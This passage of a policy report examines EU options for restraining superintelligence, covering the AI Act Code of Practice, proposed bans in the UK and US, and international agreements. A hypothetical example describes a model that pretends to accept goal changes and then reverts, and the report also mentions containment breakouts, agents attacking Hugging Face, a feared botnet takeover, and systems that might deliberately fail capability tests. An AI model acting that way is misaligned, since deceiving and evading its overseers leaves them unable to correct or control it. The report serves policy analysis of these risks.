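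The developer must judge the results against *risk tiers*, which are levels of danger it has defined beforehand. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. For loss of control, a developer might set one tier at a model that speeds up its researchers' work and a higher one at a model that runs research projects without them. The developer must also add a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves later or the safeguards fail.

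The developer has to explain why its tiers keep risk acceptable, but the Code does not define an acceptable level of risk. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template framework based mainly on this chapter. The template combines example wording with placeholders and includes a section on deciding whether risk is acceptable. A developer can copy the template's structure but still has to choose its own limits.

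Signatories then decide whether to proceed, and this decision makes the chapter relevant to superintelligence. They "will only proceed with the development" of a model, or with its release or use, "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If the risks are too high, or soon will be, the developer must keep the model off the market or restrict it as necessary. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment before continuing.

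The voluntary commitment covers development as well as sale, so in this respect it goes further than the Act's own prohibitions, which concern marketing and use. It does not create a general pause, because each developer assesses only its own model, and two companies could reach opposite conclusions about similar models.

Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and explain how the developer has used the model to build or supervise other models. For its most capable models on the market, the developer generally has to update the report at least every six months. These rules do not require the AI Office to approve the model before its release.

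### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Only a few developers have models powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply, so which companies signed matters more than how many.

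Elon Musk's company xAI signed only that chapter. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, but on loss of control it has made the same promises as OpenAI.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign the code. Meta was still absent from the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

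The Commission promises companies that sign the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. These benefits helped to attract companies, but the Code would lose much of its value if less scrutiny meant that regulators simply trusted what signatories told them. Samwald and colleagues wrote that even following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law, so signing it is not proof either.

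### An example: a model that can do AI research and resists correction

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is halfway through training a new model. At a planned check, its staff find that the model can carry out AI research projects with almost no help. They also find that when they try to change its goals, it pretends to accept the change and later goes back to its old behaviour.

The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk covers both findings. It includes the ability "to automate AI research and development" and harmful resistance to goal modification. The findings also match two of the causes in the chapter's definition of loss of control. Because a light check has turned up a warning, the company should test more broadly or more deeply, or carry out a full assessment.

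In a full assessment, the company would have to work out what could go wrong, such as the model helping to train a successor that shared its hidden goals. Outside evaluators would normally take part, with access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Since the model has already deceived its developers about its goals, the company would also have to consider whether the model was deceiving them about its abilities.

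The company then compares the results with its tiers. Suppose that, under its framework, a model that can run research projects alone is unacceptable unless the company can reliably correct it. The model fails that test, so the company may not continue developing or using it as before. It might cut the model's access to other systems, stop using it for research, or try to train the resistance out of it. It can be hard to tell when development has stopped, because further training is both a form of development and a safeguard that the Code recommends. After making these changes, the company assesses the model again and may continue if it now finds the risk acceptable.

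The company itself decides whether to proceed. The Code calls for clear responsibility at board level, and suggests that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. Outside evaluators give advice but have no veto. The company must state in its framework whether governments have any influence on decisions to proceed, but it may state that they have none.

The AI Office might not hear about the problem right away. It would already have the company's framework, but the report on this model is not due until release, and if nobody outside the company has been harmed, there may be no serious incident to report. The Office could still learn something if the company has an earlier model on the market, because the company's updated report must describe in general terms how it plans to develop that model over the next six months and how more advanced models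 may differ. If the new model breaks into somebody else's network and causes a serious security breach, the company must report that within five days of learning of the model's role.

Suppose a rival finds the same behaviour in its own model, but its framework sets the limit at a model that can replace an entire research department. The rival might conclude that its model is below the limit and carry on training. It would have to defend that choice in its framework and later in its Model Report, and the AI Office could challenge it, but the Code sets no common limit that both companies must respect.

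### Can developers be trusted to set their own limits?

The Commission has a reasonable answer to the complaint that companies are assessing themselves. The developer knows its model better than anyone else and can stop a training run faster than any regulator. A fixed limit in the law might also be out of date within a year. The Code makes a company write down its limits before it knows how a model will perform, which makes it harder to change them quietly later. It also allows outsiders to check some of the results. After release, signatories must give independent researchers free access to their most capable models and may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find, as long as the researchers follow certain rules.

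These checks work better for a model on sale than for one still in training, and the decision about superintelligence would probably have to be made during training. A company behind its competitors also has a strong reason to interpret its own tiers generously. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that companies are still under strong pressure to move quickly.

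An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026 made a related criticism. The Future Society and two other non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company uses and how its models perform in tests. The signatories want full enforcement of the current law rather than a different one, which is consistent with Benifei's request for a stronger AI Office.

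The Commission has started asking companies for some of this information. In November it published *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of a meeting of the independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to this account, the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model broke out of its containment, and what they had changed as a result. The Commission called these cases "loss-of-control incidents". Its officials evidently regard loss of control as something they can investigate under the Act today, although they were still relying on the companies' answers.

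Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators should go further and specify what safeguards they might require. One example would be cutting a model off from the internet until its developer fixes a safety problem. Clear requirements would leave each company less room to decide what is good enough, and regulators could try them without waiting for a new law.

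Another objection is that the Code is voluntary, so a reckless developer could refuse to sign. Supporters of this view reply that Article 55 binds every developer with a model in the top class on the EU market, whether or not it has signed. A developer that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Meta, which has not signed, therefore has to evaluate such models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect its systems just as Google does. It may have more to explain than Google, because it cannot point to a method that the Commission has already accepted.

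This reply is convincing for the four duties but weaker for the promise to stop, which is in the Code, because Article 55 contains nothing so explicit. The Commission could argue that a company which keeps developing a model despite an unacceptable risk has failed to "mitigate" it, particularly since Article 55 expressly covers risks from development. That reading seems sensible, but a company could answer that it was working on safeguards at the same time, and that legislators would have written a duty to stop if they had wanted one. The Commission can give its view of the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges. The Court would also have the final say on the Commission's claim, reported by Soares, that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which some lawyers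 dispute for unreleased models.

A legal principle also limits how much the Code can add. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), written while the Code was still in draft, cites Court of Justice rulings that the essential rules on a subject must be in the legislation itself and cannot be delegated. Experts writing a voluntary code can explain how to meet a duty that Parliament and the Council have created, but they cannot create a binding ban on developing a certain kind of AI. If Europeans want every developer to stop at a common limit, whether or not it has signed the Code, legislators would probably have to put that limit in the Act.

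Even with full compliance, the Act would not settle whether anyone should try to build superintelligence. A company may keep developing more capable models, at any pace, as long as it finds the risks acceptable at every stage. Those who rely on the Act can reasonably defend this, because a powerful model that people can control might do a great deal of good. At the event PauseAI described, one speaker called the Act important but said it "was not designed to address the existential risk" from the race to superintelligence. People who share that view do not think a developer should be allowed to continue just because it finds its own risks acceptable.

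## The view that the EU should prohibit superintelligence

Supporters of a ban want to take this decision away from developers. They argue that nobody can show that a superintelligent system would stay under human control, so building one should be illegal until somebody can. In September 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. He told colleagues that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

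Regulators usually let companies sell new products and tighten the rules after accidents. Advocates of a ban think this would fail with superintelligence, because a system that had outwitted its developers might leave nobody able to correct the mistake. They also oppose letting developers set their own limits. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman co-sponsoring a ban in the United States, said relying on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

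Some employees of the developers agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the American bill because superintelligence might go extremely well or extremely badly and "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. An employee who thinks this can resign, but a rival company will probably carry on with the work, whereas a legal ban would stop every company it covers at the same time.

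### The public calls

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence and not lift the ban before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

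Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. European signatories also include the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the British entrepreneur Richard Branson, the British actor Stephen Fry and Paolo Benanti, an Italian friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

The two conditions make the ban temporary in principle, but the signatories did not say who would decide when scientists agree or how to measure public support. Researchers disagree so widely about superintelligence that the first condition could keep a ban in force for decades. The second condition has little to do with safety, since it would let the public refuse a system that every expert thought controllable, as Muller's principle of 2017 would have done. An EU law would need a more definite condition, such as a decision by the Commission after advice from its scientific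 panel.

A month earlier, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including two members of the European Parliament, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for.

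The call is for an international agreement, not an EU ban on superintelligence. But the organisers' examples of possible red lines include AI that copies or greatly improves itself without permission, and AI that people could not switch off immediately if they lost control of it. These examples are close to the red line on uncontrollable AI that Metzinger remembered from the expert group.

### The February 2026 meeting in Parliament

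On 23 February 2026, Maxime Fournes, the head of the campaign group PauseAI, asked members of the European Parliament in Brussels to support a pause in the development of superintelligence. Russell warned them that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control" and that history might record this as the biggest moral failure of any government.

Russell also said that most experts put the chance of human extinction at between 10% and 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. That is higher than in the best-known survey, conducted by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023, in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The argument for a ban hardly depends on the difference, since even 5% is 500,000 times the chance that PauseAI gives for a meltdown at a nuclear power plant, which is about one in ten million. This ratio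 means little, because the nuclear figure comes from engineering calculations and the 5% from guesswork. But supporters of a ban would reply that having only guesswork is a reason not to proceed.

The politicians were sympathetic but went less far than the campaigners. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member from the centre-right European People's Party, said, "If we don't regulate the pace of development something terrible might happen." Legislators could limit that pace without banning anything. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, came closest to endorsing the campaign when she said that political momentum was building towards a moratorium. None of the members quoted in PauseAI's own account promised to table an amendment or a resolution, although PauseAI had good reason to stress the support it received.

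### From a call to a draft law

None of the versions of the AI Omnibus that the EU institutions proposed or adopted contains a ban on superintelligence. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no new prohibitions. Parliament's position added a ban on nudifier systems, and the final law also covered child sexual abuse material. This does not rule out that an individual member of Parliament proposed a ban on superintelligence, because rejected amendments do not appear in the adopted text.

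Supporters also have weaker options. Any member of Parliament can put a written question to the Commission, which must answer but usually restates existing policy. Any resident of the EU can petition Parliament. A European citizens' initiative obliges the Commission to reply formally if it gathers a million signatures, with minimum numbers from at least seven countries. None of these is a draft law, and a ban can become law only through a Commission proposal or an amendment to one.

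Article 112 of the AI Act already requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of prohibitions in Article 5 needs changing and to report its findings to Parliament and the Council. Campaigners can therefore make their case every year, and the Commission has to propose an amendment if it decides that one is necessary.

Parliament can also ask the Commission for a proposal under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Such a request needs a majority of all members, currently 361 of 720. Parliament made such a request in its 2017 robotics resolution. The Commission can refuse, but in 2019 von der Leyen promised to answer these requests with a legislative act, as long as it respected the usual limits on EU powers.

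After that, the ban would need a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments can block a law if their countries together have more than 35% of the population. France, Germany and Italy, which opposed binding duties on foundation models in 2023, together have well over 40%, so they could block the ban with one more government.

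### Would a ban be lawful?

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules that help the internal market to function. The Court of Justice has accepted this article as a basis for bans. In 2004 it upheld the EU's ban on most oral tobacco because national governments had begun to pass different rules, which obstructed trade. The EU could justify a ban on selling superintelligence in the same way, and its case would be stronger if some member states had started to pass their own bans.

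A ban on *building* superintelligence would be harder to defend on this basis. A laboratory that develops a system and never sells it may not affect trade between countries. In 2000 the Court struck down a general ban on tobacco advertising partly because much of it did nothing to help the internal market. National security is also the responsibility of each government, so a ban in the AI Act would probably not stop a member state's own military programme.

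The ban would also have to be proportionate, meaning it must be able to achieve its aim and go no further than necessary. Opponents would say that milder rules already exist in Article 55 and the Code of Practice. Advocates would answer that milder rules are useless if no known safeguard can control such a system. A ban with an end condition, like the one in the Statement, would be easier to defend than a permanent one.

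Judges would want scientific evidence as well. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists had not settled how dangerous it was to people. The judges said that lawmakers may act before the science is certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. A lawyer would find it harder to call loss of control hypothetical after the incidents of 2026 than in 2019. The UK's AI minister told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that AI agents run by several organisations had taken consequential actions their operators had not intended. But these agents were not superintelligent, and a court might still ask for evidence that more capable systems would be impossible to control.

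### The nudifier ban as a precedent

The ban on nudifier systems passed quickly partly because of its timing. Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women and, in some cases, children to make them appear undressed. The Omnibus was already before Parliament, so members could amend it instead of asking the Commission for a new proposal.

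Two parliamentary committees backed the ban in March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The full Parliament backed it on 26 March by a similarly wide margin. The ban took effect less than nine months after the committee vote. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who helped lead the work, called it "something that our citizens expect of the co-legislators".

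Hardly anyone defended the apps, and the harm was easy to recognise. A court can ask whether a picture is sexual, whether it shows an identifiable person and whether that person agreed. Developers also know how to comply. The committees exempted systems with effective measures to stop users making such images, and the final law requires reasonable safeguards.

Banning a capability is harder than banning a product such as a nudifier app, because a capability may not be visible. Inspectors would need a test for superintelligence, and the system might deliberately fail it. The ban would also have to work before the first such system existed, since afterwards might be too late. The abilities that make a system dangerous, such as planning, programming and doing research, also make it valuable, so unlike a ban on nudifier apps, a ban on superintelligence could prevent benefits such as cures for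 diseases.

Legislators could still borrow the form of the nudifier ban by prohibiting any model above a certain level of capability unless its developer has shown that people can reliably direct it and shut it down. This would resemble the present duty to reduce systemic risk, except that developers would have to show this first, rather than being allowed to continue until someone proves that they have broken a rule. Defining the level of capability would still be the hard part of drafting the ban.

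### How the British and American bills define superintelligence

Legislators outside the EU introduced two bills to prohibit superintelligence in September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the British bill, which Sobel presented to the House of Commons on 8 September. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

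| | UK bill | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| What triggers restrictions earlier | Improvement in four dangerous skills; automated AI research | Training with at least 10^25 operations; warning signs such as the ability to deceive people |
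| When restrictions end | No end date or condition | The pause ends once a new federal department is staffed and has set rules; the ban is permanent |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Progress | Second reading set for 13 November 2026 | Introduced; little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress |

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by whether a system could "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities that protect the country, rather than by comparison with people. A system of modest general intelligence would be illegal if it had this ability, while a system that was brilliant at mathematics but lacked it would be legal. The definition directly addresses the fear of losing control, but a prosecutor could hardly prove in advance that a system was able to defeat the army.

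The British bill's practical effect would therefore come from its rules on precursors. The first precursors are four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the AI can do it without meaningful human direction. A company whose model became materially better at one of them would face a legal presumption that its work carried a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had acted intentionally or recklessly.

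The other main precursor is automated AI research. Anyone who intentionally pursued it would commit a crime, even if they had no interest in superintelligence. The ban covers AI that sets the goals or methods of research to a substantial extent, unless a person approves each important stage beforehand. A laboratory could comply by having its staff approve these stages, but approval might soon become a formality if the AI worked much faster than they did.

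Companies that broke the main prohibitions could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and a court would have to order the destruction of the models involved. The British drafters ruled out following a voluntary code as a defence, whereas the European Commission treats its own voluntary code as an adequate way to comply with the law.

The American bill uses a comparison with people, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence, but it leaves open which people count and how many tasks make up "most". That could soon matter, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the day Sanders announced his plans that the company's new model might already qualify as artificial general intelligence. If it did, developers and regulators could argue for years about whether the next model was superintelligent.

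The pause in the Sanders proposal is much easier to apply because it depends on the amount of computation used to train a system. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop at once, and companies would later need a federal charter to build or sell them. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold, but crossing it only brings extra duties. The threshold is also a poor sign of superintelligence, since outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 had already passed it in 2023.

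The American list of warning signs has a similar problem, because a ban on systems that show them would, read literally, cover models that people use today. The list includes the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. Pinsent Masons reported that in one of the incidents disclosed in 2026, an AI tool had already used deception to reach its goal.

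Sanders had proposed an even simpler trigger in March, in a US Senate bill (2026) to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed protections against AI. This trigger is simpler because inspectors can see a building directly, unlike an AI system's capabilities. But data centres also run ordinary services, so this approach would restrict much activity unrelated to superintelligence.

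EU legislators who wanted a ban would face the same choice between a definition that captures what people fear but is hard to prove in court, and one that is easy to prove but also covers systems few people want to ban. Both bills address this by combining a broad prohibition with earlier triggers, and enforcement would rely mostly on those triggers.

### The UK government's refusal

More than 70 UK MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 11 September to ask him to support Sobel's bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

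Sobel's bill will probably fail. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted that bills of this kind have little chance without government backing, and that members often propose them to draw attention to an issue. In that respect the bill resembles the calls and open letters, although drafting a law has forced its supporters to say exactly what they would forbid.

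Ministers gave their reasons in more general terms. In a written answer on 28 September, Lord Wood of Anfield said that the UK preferred to regulate most AI where people use it, through existing regulators. The Commission reasoned similarly when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. The UK government has not ruled out going further. Narayan (2026) wrote to a parliamentary committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

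By the end of November, Burnham sounded more like the bill's supporters when describing the danger. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI which could build itself without human control would bring the world to "a dangerous tipping point". Sobel's bill would make much of the work on such AI a crime, whereas Burnham proposed international guardrails and independent checks on developers.

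### Would a European ban stop anyone?

Most of the companies closest to superintelligence are American, and their strongest rivals are Chinese. An EU ban might therefore mainly restrict companies that were not close to building it. The US government shows no sign of adopting a similar ban. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and his technology adviser Michael Kratsios had already said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

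Advocates reply that American companies want to sell to Europe. At the February meeting, Fournes pointed to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which changed how companies around the world handle data even though the United States took no part in it. The AI Act works in a similar way, so an American company that marketed a prohibited system in the EU could face the same fines that apply to the existing prohibitions.

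The comparison with privacy law is only partly convincing. A company cannot serve European customers without handling their data, so it has to follow the rules or leave. But it could build superintelligence without any European customers and use it for its own research. If the system were worth anything close to what developers hope, its value would far outweigh the lost European sales. The EU would have more influence if it barred from its market all the products of any company that was building superintelligence anywhere. That would be far more aggressive than the present Act, which judges each system or model separately, and harder to defend as proportionate.

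Fournes also mentioned chipmaking equipment. The most advanced AI chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, with optics by Carl Zeiss in Germany. No other company makes comparable machines, which gives Europe leverage that could affect even a developer who sells nothing there. But a new prohibition in Article 5 would not restrict exports of the machines. The Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, and chipmakers abroad already have many of the machines.

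Others hope that a ban would persuade other countries by example. In a House of Lords debate published by Westminster Brief, one speaker recalled the British committee under Mary Warnock that proposed a 14-day limit on research with human embryos. The proposal helped set a standard for the world long before scientists could keep embryos alive for 14 days. The case shows that one country can lead on a technology that does not exist yet. However, a 14-day limit is easy to check, and advocates of a superintelligence ban still lack a limit that is as easy to check.

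A ban on development would at least prevent companies from doing the work in Europe, though its effect would differ between the UK and the EU. Sobel's bill would directly affect Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading laboratories, which has its headquarters in London. The EU's best-known developer of large models, Mistral AI, is not among the leaders.

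## The view that restraint should come through international agreement

A European ban would miss most of the companies closest to superintelligence, so another group wants the EU to restrain AI together with other countries. The group includes von der Leyen, the leaders of eight EU countries and members of Parliament from rival parties. Some want governments to help companies slow down, while others want a binding treaty with inspectors to check that countries comply.

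Supporters of an international agreement argue that competition discourages restraint. Suppose two laboratories both think their next model needs six more months of safety work. If only one waits, it loses customers and investors to the other, and the world still gets an unsafe model. Both might be willing to wait if each could be sure the other was waiting too. Countries face the same problem. A law that binds only one country can't provide that assurance, but an agreement between rivals could if each side can check what the other is doing.

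In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They said the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They wanted the option of slowing down but did not say that anyone should use it yet.

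### Von der Leyen's 2026 speech

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, von der Leyen warned that advanced models could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible", and that models which improve themselves were a growing danger. She said chief executives "tell us that it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning models that help to build their own successors. She added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes these passages.

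In 2023 she had read out a warning about extinction and then offered start-ups more computing power. This time she endorsed slowing down but still proposed no law to bring it about. In its summary of her plans, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission promised to bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe can "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", and to keep working with like-minded partners on evaluating models, verification and early warning of danger.

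Von der Leyen named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners. She greeted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, at the start of her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, and she also offered his country associate membership of the EU, including a technology alliance. Neither Canada nor the UK can slow the American AI companies by itself. But the UK has Google DeepMind and a government institute that tests frontier models, so it would bring practical resources to such a partnership.

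Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting with the laboratories and did not say which ones she would invite, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*. It is unclear whether the meeting has taken place.

The Commission could help there, because it enforces EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids competitors to agree to limit technical development, and a joint promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to improve their models more slowly would look much like such an agreement. An agreement can be exempt if it brings benefits that consumers share, and the Commission can declare in the public interest that a particular agreement is lawful. This would remove one obstacle in Europe, but American antitrust law would still apply.

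In the same speech, von der Leyen said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. She also called for a massive increase in European computing capacity, according to ABC Color's *Von der Leyen respalda ralentizar la IA de frontera* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Europeans mostly use the computers to run existing models. But Americans have some reason to distrust the proposal, because slower frontier development would hurt Europe less than the United States and give European companies time to catch up.

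Some Europeans disliked the speech too. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, told Soares and Jahangir that she was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute found the speech unusually direct about the risks. But he said Brussels still had no clear red lines, and no credible answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system was under human control. His second point is more serious, because talks about pace are based on the assumption that companies will eventually make their systems safe, and don't address what happens if the companies cannot.

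### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) four days before the speech. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that, after OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face, he feared a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

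He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access to its premises and systems, much like the access its employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, and they examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
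3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The step would fill a gap in the EU's Code of Practice, under which outside evaluators test a model but need not be present during training.

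Amodei's plan is much milder than a ban. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep developing more powerful systems but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He also thinks a slowdown made little sense when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave.

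Amodei became more specific in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and provide for pacing the frontier in general. The speed limits come closest to restricting superintelligence, since many researchers expect self-improving AI to be the fastest route to it. But he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

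Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed the call by Anthropic's chief executive for everyone to slow down, saying that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the plan, according to Stanciuc. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects to the person making the proposal. He agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he does not want the industry to regulate itself, and he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive made the call.

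A slowdown agreed among the leading companies could protect their lead, but the company in front would also give up the most, so the motive is hard to judge from outside. The practical answer to Karpf is to have someone other than the companies set the pace, and Amodei moves in that direction in his November outline by asking for legislation.

### The call by 20 countries

On 21 September, five days after her speech, von der Leyen and leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies for safety protocols with independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents.

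The signatories' third request, which went furthest, was for members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability. The signatories did not say what those states should do once they met. The states could agree to stop development at that point or issue a statement. Still, governments seldom commit in advance even to discussing a technology at a fixed level of capability, and advocates of a ban have had trouble defining such a threshold.

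Eight of the EU's 27 members appear on the list: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. France, Italy and Poland do not, and neither do the UK, the United States and China. The statement remained open for other leaders to join. Germany signed even though its government had joined France and Italy in 2023 in opposing binding duties on foundation models.

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the call but wanted more. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Brakel, the institute's policy director, backed the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, who had urged an immediate limit on recursive self-improvement until researchers know how to make it safe. Brakel also warned governments not to shield companies from liability in return for their cooperation.

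### Treaty proposals in Parliament

Members of the European Parliament discussed stricter ideas in Strasbourg on 22 October. Lagodinsky, one of the two members who had signed the call for AI red lines, asked for a "strategic AI restraint treaty" similar to past arms control treaties. It would have binding rules and include the United States and China, according to Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*.

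Lagodinsky wants to build the treaty on the Hiroshima AI Process, through which the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. That gives negotiators a text to start from. But the code is voluntary and China is not in the G7, so he would have to make the rules binding and persuade China to accept a text it had no part in writing.

Voss, the German conservative who in 2021 listed superintelligence among "hypothetical concepts", has since proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He also wants mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market, incident reporting, and liability rules. EU law already requires developers of the most powerful models to test them and report serious incidents, so the main change would be inspectors who answer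 to many countries. Because his testing requirement covers only systems that enter the market, it could miss one that a company used only for its own research.

Members from different parties supported talking to other countries. McNamara said the EU had to talk to people it disagreed with, "and that means talking to China". A month earlier he had said that the EU "has already legislated for exactly this scenario", as quoted in LaCasse's *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities*. The two statements are consistent, since he could think the AI Act is good enough for Europe and still want other countries to have something like it. The Maltese social democrat Alex Agius Saliba asked for a global forum that would include the United States and China. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, objected to leaving the initiative with Amodei and said that technology "cannot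 be governed by a blog post". Members disagreed more about rules within the EU. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said Europe must also lead in developing AI.

Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, answered for the Commission. He pointed to existing forums, including the G7, the G20, the United Nations, the OECD and the Council of Europe, and said the EU wanted to advance work on evaluation and verification.

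One of these forums, the Council of Europe, has already produced a binding treaty. The EU, the UK and the United States signed its Framework Convention on AI in September 2024. Each party must assess whether uses of AI that threaten human rights, democracy or the rule of law need "a moratorium or ban", but the convention leaves the decision to each country. It also exempts national security and most research on systems that are not yet in use. Governments have thus agreed to consider bans on some uses of AI, but the convention does not limit the development of superintelligence.

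### The November resolution

Soares reports that in October the Committee on Constitutional Affairs backed a proposal for an AI agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation. Parliament then adopted a resolution on the institutional aspects of AI on 12 November, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions.

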